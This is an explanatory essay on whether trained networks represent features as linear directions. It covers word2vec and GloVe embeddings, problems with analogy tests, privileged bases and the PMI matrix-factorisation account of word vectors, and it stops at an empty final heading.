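# Semantic directions in word embeddings and the early evidence that trained networks form interpretable features

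## What are a feature and a direction in a trained network?

A neural network is a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable values called weights. A training procedure starts the weights at random and changes them little by little until the network does some task well, such as guessing a missing word or naming the object in a photograph. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so they come with no explanation of how the network does the task. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network has learned by studying the numbers inside it.

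Much of this research rests on the idea that a network represents a property of its input, such as the gender of a noun or a curve in an image, as a direction in a space of numbers. Two kinds of finding made this idea popular in the 2010s. Arithmetic on word vectors seemed to work (king minus man plus woman lands near queen), and single units in image and text networks seemed to respond to things people can name. Judging either finding requires some geometry and care with the word "feature", because researchers still disagree about what it means.

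### Vectors and the angles between them

A vector is a list of numbers. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, or the arrow from the origin to that point. Three hundred numbers specify a point or arrow in 300-dimensional space, which we can't draw, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose a model has assigned "cat" the vector (3, 4), "dog" (4, 3) and "invoice" (4, −3). The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. For cat and dog it is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and for cat and invoice it is 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0. The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them, so it is common to divide it by both lengths. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, which is 5 for all three words here. Dividing gives 24/(5×5) = 0.96 for cat and dog, and 0 for cat and invoice. This quotient is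 called the cosine similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Doubling cat to (6, 8) would double its dot products but would not change its cosine similarities.

A direction is the way a vector points, regardless of its length. The dot product of a vector with a vector of length one measures how far the first extends in the direction of the second. Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives the offset from the first word to the second. The offset from "cat" to "dog", for example, is (4, 3) − (3, 4) = (1, −1). If the offset is roughly the same from "man" to "woman", from "uncle" to "aunt", and between many other such pairs, its direction may represent the difference in meaning that the pairs share.

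### How neighbouring words become vectors

Word vectors are based on an old idea in linguistics, that words with similar contexts have similar meanings. J. R. Firth popularised it in the 1950s with the remark that a word is characterised by the company it keeps. "Cemetery" and "graveyard" may seldom appear in the same sentence, but both appear near "buried" and "funeral", so someone who knew neither word could guess that they are close in meaning.

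In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) turned the idea into a fast training procedure called skip-gram, one of the methods in the word2vec software. In its simplest form, each word has two vectors that start out random. The procedure uses vector v when the word is the current word and vector u when it is a neighbour of the current word. It moves through a text one word at a time. At each word, it draws a random number R between 1 and 10 and takes the R words before and the R words after as the words to predict. Because R is often small, training includes near neighbours more often than distant ones.

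For each of these neighbours the model makes a prediction. It takes the dot product of the current word's v with the u of every word in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training then corrects the vector:

v ← v + η·(u_seen − ū)

Here u_seen is the vector of the neighbour that actually occurred in the text, ū is the average of all the neighbour vectors weighted by their predicted probabilities, and η is a small step size. The update moves v towards u_seen and away from ū. The procedure makes matching corrections to the u vectors, then goes on to the next word. This is stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks by many small corrections, each based on a little of the data. Words with similar neighbours get similar corrections, so their vectors move closer together, although no step in the procedure refers to meaning.

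Mikolov and colleagues worked with a news corpus of about six billion words and a vocabulary of a million, and scoring the whole vocabulary at every step is slow. They replaced the full comparison with a series of yes-or-no decisions down a binary tree, in which the u vectors belong to the tree's forks instead of to words. They also left out the nonlinear hidden layer of earlier language models because they thought a simpler model trained on far more text might do better.

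### Layers, activations and neurons

Skip-gram is a very simple network that looks up a vector and takes dot products. Most networks stack several layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. The usual example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a single layer could replace the whole stack, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by their product.

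Each neuron in a layer outputs a number called its activation. The neuron computes the dot product of its weights and the input, then applies the nonlinearity, so one can think of the weights as a template and the activation as a measure of how well the input fits it. The layer's activations together form another vector, with one axis per neuron.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep a running vector called the residual stream for each position in the text. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write this vector as the sum of the word's initial embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Some of these additions come from attention modules, which carry information between positions. Others come from multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which expand the vector into a much larger space, apply a nonlinearity to each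 coordinate, and project the result back.

### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and a vector is the sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

x1·W1 + x2·W2 + …

Each W is a feature's direction in the space of activations, and each x is a number measuring how strongly that feature is present. The directions of cat and invoice from the earlier example, shortened to length one, are W1 = (0.6, 0.8) and W2 = (0.8, −0.6). If the first feature is present with strength 5 and the second with strength 10, the activation vector is (3, 4) + (8, −6) = (11, −2). Neither coordinate is 5 or 10, but anyone who knows the two directions can recover both strengths with dot products. The dot product with W1 is 6.6 − 1.6 = 5, and the dot product with W2 is 8.8 + 1.2 = 10.

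The readings are exact because the two directions are perpendicular. When directions overlap, each active feature slightly changes the readings of the others. This interference is the drawback of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

A network may need many nonlinear steps to detect a dog in a photograph, but for the representation to be linear, only the last step, which turns the strength of the "dog" feature into a vector, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This is a weakness in the idea, because a representation that isn't linear in the obvious features can count as linear if one chooses a contrived enough list of features.

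The best argument for expecting networks to represent features linearly is that the next layer can read such features easily. Each neuron in that layer starts by taking a dot product, so it can detect a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas a feature encoded in a more complicated way would need extra layers to decode. This makes linear representations likely, but not necessarily universal. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions, from a strong version, that linear features are the best description of all concepts. They find good support for the weak version and substantial counterexamples to the strong one, including features spread over several interacting subspaces.

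### Which axes mean anything?

If features are directions, the coordinate axes are the obvious ones to try first, but there is a simple argument that the axes of a word embedding have no particular reason to be meaningful. To test one, we could sort the vocabulary by, say, the 17th number in each word vector and see whether the order reflects some property of the words.

Suppose we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix M, a linear transformation that can be undone, and apply the inverse of M to the weights that act on those vectors. The two changes cancel, so the model computes exactly what it did before, though its coordinates are different. In the small example, if M doubles the first coordinate, cat becomes (6, 4). The weights (1, 1), which gave 3 + 4 = 7 for cat, become (½, 1), which give ½ × 6 + 4 = 7. M could also mix the coordinates, spreading the old 17th number across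 all of them.

The doubling also changes cosine similarity. Invoice becomes (8, −3), and its cosine similarity with cat rises from 0 to about 0.58. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that the same problem affects word2vec and GloVe, another popular embedding method. In both, the training objective depends only on the product of the word matrix and the context matrix, so every invertible M yields an equally good solution, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve cosine similarity. For vectors with d coordinates, the paper counts d(d+1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change an embedding that alter its cosines but not its objective, or 45,149 for a 300-dimensional embedding. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves that, in one of the two matrices, one can set as many vectors as there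 are dimensions to the rows of any invertible matrix and adjust the rest so that the likelihood of the data stays the same.

A training run settles on one solution because of its random start and its update rule. Carrington and colleagues suspect that one embedding's apparent advantage over another in published tests is partly an accident of which solution training reached.

If the offset from man to woman equals the offset from king to queen, the two remain equal after multiplication by M, because M acts on both alike, even though it can change axes and angles. A linear representation also stays linear, with M·W1 in place of W1. So whether a property has a direction does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but which word is nearest by cosine partly does.

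With a ReLU between two layers, one can no longer rotate the activations and undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights, because the order of rotation and ReLU matters. ReLU turns (4, −3) into (4, 0). Rotating the vector by a quarter turn first gives (3, 4), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (4, −3). *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) gives the general result, though for the rules that update weights in training. A fixed function applied to each coordinate separately commutes with all rotations only if it is linear. Commuting with a half turn requires the function f to send 0 to 0. Rotating (t, 0) by an angle θ then requires f(t·cos θ) = cos θ·f(t) for every angle, which holds only if f multiplies by a constant.

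A layer with such a function therefore has what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning that its axes are special because the architecture treats each one separately. They reserve the word "neuron" for these axes. A word embedding or the residual stream has coordinates but, in this usage, no neurons, and it makes little sense to ask whether coordinate 17 is interpretable. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes, but in language models they often don't.

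In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other, although in theory the stream has no special axes and such values should be spread out. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model of 200 million parameters in which a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280. When they rotated the whole model at random and adjusted every matrix to compensate, its loss barely changed. The trained network therefore did not depend on its particular axes, so something in the training process had aligned the large values with them. After ruling out the normalisation layers and finding strong evidence against rounding errors, they provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the correction to each weight separately.

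Later work supports the suspicion. In a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, the effect disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam, though the language model had only 12 million parameters. Singh attributes the effect to Adam squaring gradients coordinate by coordinate, an operation that does not commute with rotation. These findings don't make the outlier coordinates meaningful. The compression method in *PrismQuant* (2026) makes practical use of the rotational symmetry by rotating a language model's residual stream into more convenient axes and absorbing the rotation entirely into the weights.

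### What counts as a feature?

All this assumes we know what the features are. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and were not fully satisfied with any of them.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes too much. "Cat" and "car" look like features, and separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones. "Cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two features, but it is also a function of the input, so this definition doesn't distinguish it from "cat" or "car".

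Requiring instead that people understand the property would make a network's features depend on human vocabulary. The published examples meet this requirement, perhaps because people chose them. But AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, may well rely on some chemical regularity that no chemist has described yet, and it would be odd to say that the regularity becomes a feature only when someone names it.

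Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors meet this definition, since they appear in many kinds of vision networks above a certain size. They admit that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to the properties that most need it, those seen only in neurons that respond to other properties too. Calling such a property a feature means predicting that a network nobody has built would give it its own neuron, and even very large models may keep many of their features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote with this definition in mind but thought it unwise to commit to one early.

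Researchers still don't agree on what a feature is. An appendix to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the things they call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Some of the confusion, though, is only verbal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network that represents, from the content, which is what it represents. For example, a direction is a vehicle whose content might be "female" or "curved". The large-network definition is circular because it uses a vehicle, the neuron, to decide which contents count as features.

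Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, rather than the concept it is associated with. The structure's activation must both predict the concept and have a causal effect on the behaviour connected with it. The causal requirement is a useful addition because testing it requires an experiment, in which researchers strengthen or suppress the structure and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but as the survey notes, even this result does not show that the model represents refusal by that direction alone. The survey still leaves unclear whether a feature must represent something humans can understand. It allows concepts that have no natural human description, but a page later describes features as representations of human-interpretable concepts.

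## Does king minus man plus woman give queen?

The best-known example of word arithmetic comes from *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. They took their word vectors from a recurrent language model, a network that processes a text one word at a time and predicts the next word from a running record of the earlier ones. It also learns a vector for every word, and the prediction task doesn't require these vectors to be arranged in any particular way. Yet when the researchers subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and added the vector for "woman", the nearest word to the result was "queen".

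To see how general this was, they put together a test of 8,000 questions about the grammatical forms of nouns, verbs and adjectives. Each question gives a pair of related words, a and a*, and a third word b, and asks for the word b* that completes the second pair. For "big is to bigger as small is to what?", the method computes

small + (bigger − big)

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that point. In the word2vec paper of the same year, Mikolov and colleagues tried the test on recurrent vectors of 640 numbers, which gave the right answer 35% of the time. The vocabulary had 82,000 words, so random guessing would have scored almost nothing.

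### The word2vec results

The word2vec paper also introduced a broader test, which later researchers call the Google set. It has 8,869 semantic questions in five categories, such as capitals and currencies, and 10,675 syntactic questions in nine, such as plurals and superlatives. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand and combined them into questions. For instance, they used 68 large American cities and their states to make about 2,500 questions of the form "Chicago is to Illinois as Stockton is to what?" Only the exact word they expected counted as correct, so synonyms were marked wrong.

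The four models compared had the same 320 million words of training text and vectors of 640 numbers. The recurrent model, which had taken about eight weeks to train on a single processor, answered 9% of the semantic questions and 36% of the syntactic ones correctly. An older type of network, which predicts each word from the eight before it, reached 23% and 53%. CBOW, the other word2vec method, which predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, reached 24% and 64%. Skip-gram did far better than the rest on the semantic questions, with 55%, and reached 59% on the syntactic ones.

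More text and longer vectors each improved accuracy, but they helped much more together. On questions limited to the 30,000 most frequent words, CBOW scored 13.4% with vectors of 50 numbers and 24 million words of text. Lengthening the vectors to 600 numbers raised this to 24.0%, and increasing the text to 783 million words raised it to 23.2%. Doing both raised it to 50.4%. The best model in the paper, a skip-gram model with vectors of 1,000 numbers and six billion words of text, correctly answered 66.1% of the semantic questions and 65.1% of the syntactic ones. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, improved the best models' accuracy by about ten percentage points.

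Most questions in the semantic half of the test are about geography, so a high semantic score largely reflects success with those questions. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) lists the number of questions in each category. By its figures, 8,363 of the 8,869 semantic questions are about capitals, American states or currencies. The other 506 are about gender, the relation in the king and queen example.

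With copper and Cu as the example pair, skip-gram correctly gave Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but it gave plutonium for uranium. With Berlusconi and Silvio, it gave Nicolas for Sarkozy but Medvedev for Putin. With Microsoft and its head, Ballmer, it gave Yahoo for Google. Each wrong answer is closely associated with the word in the question but does not have the requested relation to it. Some of the correct answers may also be just close associates that happen to be the expected word.

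### The rule against repeating a question word

When Mikolov and colleagues search for the nearest word, they discard the words in the question, an important detail that they mention in a parenthesis. The answer to king − man + woman therefore cannot be "king", "man" or "woman".

A small example with invented vectors shows how much can depend on this rule. Let king be (1, 0, 0) and queen (0.9, 0.44, 0), and let the offset from man to woman be (0, 0.2, 0.5). Adding the offset to king gives (1, 0.2, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.88 with king and 0.87 with queen. The nearest word is therefore king, but the rule excludes it, so the answer is queen. The equation treats the offset from king to queen as equal to the offset from man to woman, but here the first is (−0.1, 0.44, 0), and the cosine between the two is only 0.36. Adding the offset even reduces the similarity to queen, from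 0.90 for king alone to 0.87.

Real embeddings behave much like this. Linzen tested skip-gram vectors, trained on web pages and the English Wikipedia, on the Google set and allowed every word as an answer. The nearest word to b + (a* − a) was b itself in 93% of cases and a* in another 5%. All other words, including the correct one, made up the remaining 2%.

The rule is defensible if the aim is to solve analogies, since, as Linzen concedes, anyone who understands the puzzle would also avoid repeating a word from the question. It becomes a problem when researchers treat the score as evidence about geometry, because a point that lies nearest to "king" doesn't show that the offset leads to "queen". The rule also distorts studies that use analogies to look for gender bias, because it rules out "doctor" as an answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?"

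The effect of excluding the question words as answers differs between embeddings. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, measured it on GloVe vectors of three sizes. With the question words excluded, accuracy on the Google set rose from 46% for 50 dimensions to 63% for 100 and 72% for 300. With them allowed as answers, accuracy was 30%, 33% and 19%, so the largest vectors did worst. The improvement with dimension in the word2vec paper may also depend on the exclusion, though Schluter did not test those models.

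She also objects to the common practice of scaling all word vectors to length one before the test, which discards any information in their lengths. Without scaling, accuracy drops from 46% to 21% for the 50-dimensional vectors but only from 72% to 65% for the 300-dimensional ones, so scaling explains little of the larger vectors' success.

### Finding the answer without the offset

If b* is often the nearest neighbour of b, a method that ignores the example pair should also do well. Linzen tested this with several deliberately poor methods, all of which still excluded the question words as answers. One ignored a and a* and returned the nearest neighbour of b. Another ignored only a and returned the word closest to a* and b together. A third subtracted the offset instead of adding it.

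For plurals, taking the nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. With the invented vectors, for example, subtracting woman − man from king gives (1, −0.2, −0.5), which still has a cosine of 0.71 with queen, so queen is again the answer if no other word is closer. A good score on plurals may therefore mean only that nouns lie close to their plurals.

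The offset did improve accuracy. In Linzen's main embedding, the standard method averaged 60% accuracy over the 14 categories, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour of b and 31% for the method that ignored only a. The standard method beat both in every category, but by widely varying margins. For superlatives, such as "easy" and "easiest", the nearest neighbour was seldom right, so success there is better evidence for a consistent offset.

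He also compared three embeddings trained with different amounts of surrounding text. The one trained on two words on either side had the lowest overall score, 53%, but the largest lead over the simple methods, and so offered the most evidence of consistent offsets. Researchers who chose embeddings by their analogy scores may have been selecting ones where the right answer happened to be a near neighbour.

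Linzen also tested the offsets by reversing the questions. If the offset from singular to plural is constant, subtracting it from the plural should give the singular, and accuracy should be about the same in both directions. Instead, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and the categories where it fell most tended to be those where the nearest-neighbour method also lost accuracy. Accuracy on American cities fell from 69% to 17%, partly because many cities belong to one state. Sacramento and Los Angeles could have the same offset to California only if they had the same vector, so no constant offset can be exactly right. But accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, although each country in that category has one capital, so many-to-one relations do not explain all of the drop.

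In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) went further, rejecting constant offsets both as a benchmark and as an account of how embeddings represent relations. They found that accuracy falls as the words get less similar, even with two alternative methods that scored better than the simple offset. This is a good reason to reject the benchmark but a weaker reason to reject the account, because a shared direction can exist even when a poor test fails to isolate it.

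Similar shortcuts have appeared in more capable models. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a survey by Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), discusses a 2023 comparison with children in which the language models RoBERTa and GPT-3 did about as well as 11-year-olds. Closer examination suggested that the models solved some questions by associating candidate answers with the third word, without using the example pair.

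### Why clusters are not enough

Schluter's objection is more theoretical. Training should gather nationalities such as "Dane", "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" into one group, and languages such as "Danish", "French" and "Spanish" into another. But this grouping doesn't require "Dane" to have the same position in its group as "Danish" has in the other.

She imagines shuffling the vectors among the nationalities, so that "Dane" gets the vector of "Frenchman", and so on, while the languages keep their own vectors. The average similarity among the nationalities does not change, because the group still contains the same vectors, but the analogies now give wrong answers.

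This shows that clustering does not imply analogies, but training could still produce them because it does more than form clusters. "Dane" and "Danish" both tend to occur near "Copenhagen", while "Frenchman" does not. Giving "Dane" the vector of "Frenchman" would leave the clusters just as tight but make the model worse at predicting the words around "Dane". Whether training lines up the pairs therefore has to be measured.

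The familiar pictures of parallel arrows don't settle the question either. Researchers usually make them with principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the directions in which they vary most. If the data include only countries and capitals, and the two groups form separate clusters, the main direction will tend to run from one cluster to the other. As Schluter points out, lines between the clusters will then look roughly parallel. They would look much the same if they joined each country to the wrong capital.

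### What goes into an analogy score

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, accept that the test is flawed but ask whether the regularities exist anyway. They begin by taking the score apart. Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for the offset b* − b. Apart from a division by the lengths, the similarity between the landing point b + o_a and the expected answer b* is

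b·b* + o_a·o_b + o_a·b

The first term measures how similar the two words of the second pair are to each other. The second measures how well the offsets agree, which is what the test was meant to measure. The third is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest. In the king and queen example, the three terms are 0.9, 0.088 and 0, so almost the whole score comes from the similarity of king and queen.

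Fournier and colleagues then computed the terms for skip-gram vectors trained on Google News. They used BATS, a test set with forty relations of fifty word pairs each. As in the invented example, the similarity between b and b* was usually the largest term. The agreement between offsets was smaller for almost every relation, but it was always positive.

The same algebra explains why b tends to win when the rule allows it as an answer. Compared with king, queen loses 0.1 because it is not identical to king, and gains only 0.088 from the agreement between offsets. For word vectors of length one, the loss is half the squared length of the offset from b to b*, and the gain is the product of the two offsets' lengths and the cosine between them. The gain has to exceed the loss for b* to score higher than b, so if the offsets are equally long, the cosine has to exceed 0.5.

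This also answers a suggestion by Schluter, and by Rogers and colleagues, that the method returns b because the offsets are too short to move the result away from it. Fournier and colleagues point out that o_a and o_b have similar lengths, so if o_b is long enough to reach b*, then o_a is too. The offsets are about as long as the word vectors, but o_a mostly points in a different direction. In the invented example, the 0.5 in the third coordinate moves the sum away from both king and queen, into a region where there may be no words, and king is still the closest word.

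### Measuring shared directions

A low score on the analogy test therefore does not rule out a shared direction among related pairs. Levy and Goldberg (2014) tried choosing the answer by the direction of the offset alone, and the method failed on questions it had solved before. This does not rule out a shared direction either, since even a weak one might be real. To judge whether it is, we need to know how much agreement to expect by chance. Fournier and colleagues propose two scores for this purpose.

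Their offset concentration score is the average cosine similarity between the offsets of a relation. With N word pairs, and each offset o_i scaled to length one, it is

OCS = (1 / N(N − 1)) · Σ o_i·o_j, summed over all i and j with i ≠ j

It would be 1 if all the offsets were parallel, but it can be well above zero simply because countries occupy one region and capitals another. Every offset from a country to a capital then points in broadly the same direction, whether it goes from France to Paris or from France to Beijing.

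The pairing consistency score directly tests the possibility that Schluter raised. It keeps the start words in place and shuffles the end words, so that France might go with Beijing and China with Ottawa. It compares the cosines between true offsets with the cosines between shuffled ones, over fifty shuffles. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true set is higher than one from a shuffled set. A score of 0.5 means correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means the true offsets are always more parallel.

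The results below are for the Google News vectors. Inflections change a word's grammatical form, such as from singular to plural. Derivations make new words, such as "reacquired" from "acquired". Encyclopedic relations include capitals and animal sounds, and lexical relations include synonyms and antonyms.

| Relation type | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with question words allowed | Offset concentration | Offset concentration after shuffling | Pairing consistency |
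|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivations | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections show best that the analogy test can both overstate and understate how parallel the offsets are. Accuracy is 68.6% when the question words are excluded as answers, but the offsets' average cosine is only about 0.3, well below the 0.5 they would typically need. Allowing the question words cuts accuracy to 9.9%, even though there is evidence of some shared direction: the true offsets are more parallel than the shuffled ones in about 85 of 100 comparisons.

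The offsets of encyclopedic relations are more concentrated than those of derivations, but shuffling the pairings hardly changes this, so most of the agreement comes from where the two groups of words lie. Replacing the start words with random vocabulary gives a slightly higher concentration, 0.204, than the true pairs. When both words in every pair are random, concentration falls to zero, so the effect requires at least one end of the offsets to lie in a coherent region.

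Encyclopedic relations are also unusual because their accuracy doesn't fall when the question words are allowed as answers. Allowing these words can produce gains only if one of them is sometimes the right answer. This happens when two pairs share an end word, as when two people have the same occupation, and these small gains probably cancel the losses. In GloVe, however, the same change reduces encyclopedic accuracy from 28.1% to 12.2%.

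### Which relations have a shared direction?

In word2vec, inflections clearly have a shared direction that leads from each word to its own partner. Derivations do too, though less consistently. For encyclopedic and lexical relations, pairing consistency is only a little above chance, so on average there is little sign of such a direction. These are averages over whole types of relation, and a particular relation may do better or worse, so they don't show whether there is a shared direction for gender, which includes many pairs besides king and queen.

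The pattern is similar in other embeddings. GloVe scores 0.860 for inflections and 0.550 for lexical relations. Numberbatch, which also draws on a hand-built database of general knowledge, has the most consistent offsets of the six embeddings that Fournier and colleagues tested, with 0.924 for inflections and 0.674 for encyclopedic relations. But it comes second to last for inflections on the standard analogy test, with 36.0%.

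Grammatical questions get the best results, but Petersen and colleagues consider them a poor test of analogical reasoning, since anyone can form "zooping" from the invented verb "zoop" without knowing what it means. Word2vec, however, can't rely on the "-ing" ending, because it treats each word as an indivisible unit and has no access to its spelling. If the offset from "walk" to "walking" resembles the offset from "read" to "reading", the resemblance has to come from the contexts in which these words appear.

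Even for inflections, a shared direction accounts for only part of each offset. The rest is specific to each pair, and averaging several offsets helps because these parts largely cancel. If the offsets of a relation have cosines of about 0.3 with one another, the average of ten of them has a cosine of about 0.49 with the offset of an eleventh pair. This fits the ten-point improvement that Mikolov and colleagues got from averaging, and it suggests that a single pair such as man and woman gives a poor estimate of a direction.

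The average offset may not be the best estimate either. In *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes*, Kennedy, Schofield and colleagues (2020) measured offsets in 19 embeddings and found mean cosines of 0.05 to 0.11. These are lower than most of the figures above, perhaps because Kennedy and colleagues included several correct answers for some start words, whereas Fournier and colleagues kept one. Instead of averaging the offsets, Kennedy and colleagues looked for a flat boundary separating a relation's start words from its end words, and used the direction perpendicular to it.

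They gave each method one score, which combined how many of the correct words it found with how highly it ranked them. On the Google News vectors, adding the average offset scored 0.35, and their method, which also used a classifier to recognise likely end words, scored 0.58. Their method was the best in all 19 embeddings, and it still located answers best when they removed the classifier from every method. All these tests allowed the question words as answers.

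This success does not require the pairs to have similar offsets. A boundary between countries and capitals gives a direction from one class to the other, and any capital can be used to find it. An earlier method by Drozd and colleagues, which scored 0.54 on the same vectors, answered "Tokyo is to Japan as what is to France?" without using offsets, by searching for a word that belongs to the same class as Tokyo and lies close to France. Paris meets both conditions even if the offset from France to Paris has little in common with the offset from Japan to Tokyo.

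## Why does training on neighbouring words produce directions?

Skip-gram is trained to predict neighbouring words, not to make offsets parallel. If the offsets of plurals or verb forms still agree better than chance, the agreement must come from regularities in the text, from the way training compresses them, or from both. In two 2014 papers, Levy and Goldberg began to separate these possibilities. In one, they worked out which numbers the word vectors approximate. In the other, they found that those numbers already support analogies before any network compresses them.

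### The table behind the vectors

Later in 2013, Mikolov and colleagues introduced negative sampling, a simpler alternative to skip-gram's binary tree. Each time a word w appears beside a neighbour c, the procedure also pairs w with k words drawn at random. The model converts the dot product v·u of a pair's two vectors into an estimated probability that the pair is real rather than random, 1/(1 + e^(−v·u)). Training raises this estimate for real pairs and lowers it for random ones.

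Suppose the model could set the dot product of every pair freely. Let P(w,c) be the share of all neighbouring pairs that consist of w and c, and let P(w) and P(c) be the frequencies of the two words. Random draws produce the same pair at a rate of k·P(w)·P(c), so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is

P(w,c) / (P(w,c) + k·P(w)·P(c))

Setting this equal to 1/(1 + e^(−v·u)) and solving for the dot product gives

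v·u = log[ P(w,c) / (P(w)·P(c)) ] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Suppose each makes up one in a thousand words of a text. By chance, they would form one in a million neighbouring pairs. If they actually form eight in a million, their PMI is ln 8, or about 2.08. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means that they occur together less often.

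Levy and Goldberg (2014) derived this result in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* and pointed out that it makes skip-gram a way of factorising a matrix. The matrix has a row for every word, a column for every neighbour, and the PMI minus log k in each cell. Factorising it means finding two sets of short vectors whose dot products reproduce the cells. With 100,000 words, the matrix has ten billion cells, while two sets of 300-dimensional vectors contain only 60 million numbers. The vectors therefore can't reproduce the matrix exactly, and the formula doesn't determine which approximation training will find.

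The obvious way to find short vectors is singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique that minimises the total squared error. Levy and Goldberg found that SVD did at least as well as skip-gram on tests of word similarity but worse on analogies. They suspected this was because skip-gram gives more weight to frequent pairs, whereas SVD treats all cells alike.

Their other paper, *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (2014), uses the table without compressing it, so a word's vector is its row, with one coordinate for each possible neighbour. These vectors are very long, but each coordinate has a plain meaning, such as how strongly the word is associated with "she". Lee notes in the thesis *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) that analogies can also be solved by adding and subtracting these vectors. No neural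 network produced them, so at least part of the structure must already be in the counts.

### Why ratios of probabilities matter

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, gave a reason to expect it there. To find out what distinguishes ice from steam, we could look at how often other words appear near each of them. Raw frequencies are a poor guide, because "water" is common near both. The ratio of the two frequencies is much more informative. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois reproduce the GloVe figures, given here as occurrences per million:

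| Context word | Near "ice" | Near "steam" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| solid | 190 | 22 | 8.9 |
| gas | 66 | 780 | 0.085 |
| water | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1.36 |
| fashion | 17 | 18 | 0.96 |

"Solid" and "gas" have ratios far from 1, in opposite directions. "Water", which is related to both, and "fashion", which is related to neither, have ratios close to 1.

GloVe uses logarithms to turn these ratios into differences between vectors. It trains the dot product of two word vectors, plus a constant for each word, to match the logarithm of the number of times the words occur together. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the dot product of the offset ice − steam with the vector of "solid" gives the logarithm of the ratio for "solid", apart from a constant. The offset between two words therefore records which contexts distinguish them. GloVe also gives less weight to rare pairs,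 whose counts are noisy, and caps the weight of very frequent ones.

The same reasoning applies to king and queen. Lee sets out the assumption, which both Levy and Goldberg and the GloVe paper used, that for most context words χ

p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman) ≈ p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen)

Both ratios are about 1 for "sleep" or "food" and far from 1 for "he" or "she". In the long PMI vectors, the coordinate of man − woman for a context word χ is exactly the logarithm of the ratio on the left, because the frequency of χ cancels. Likewise, the coordinate of king − queen is the logarithm of the ratio on the right. If the two ratios were equal for every χ, the four words would form a perfect parallelogram.

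But they can't be equal for every word. Lee includes "Henry" and "Elizabeth" among the context words that aren't gender-neutral, but monarchs' names should distinguish king from queen much more sharply than man from woman. Differences like this would make part of each offset specific to its pair, as Fournier and colleagues found even for grammatical relations. The assumption also doesn't explain why the parallelogram should remain when training compresses the table into a few hundred dimensions.

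### Four attempts at a proof

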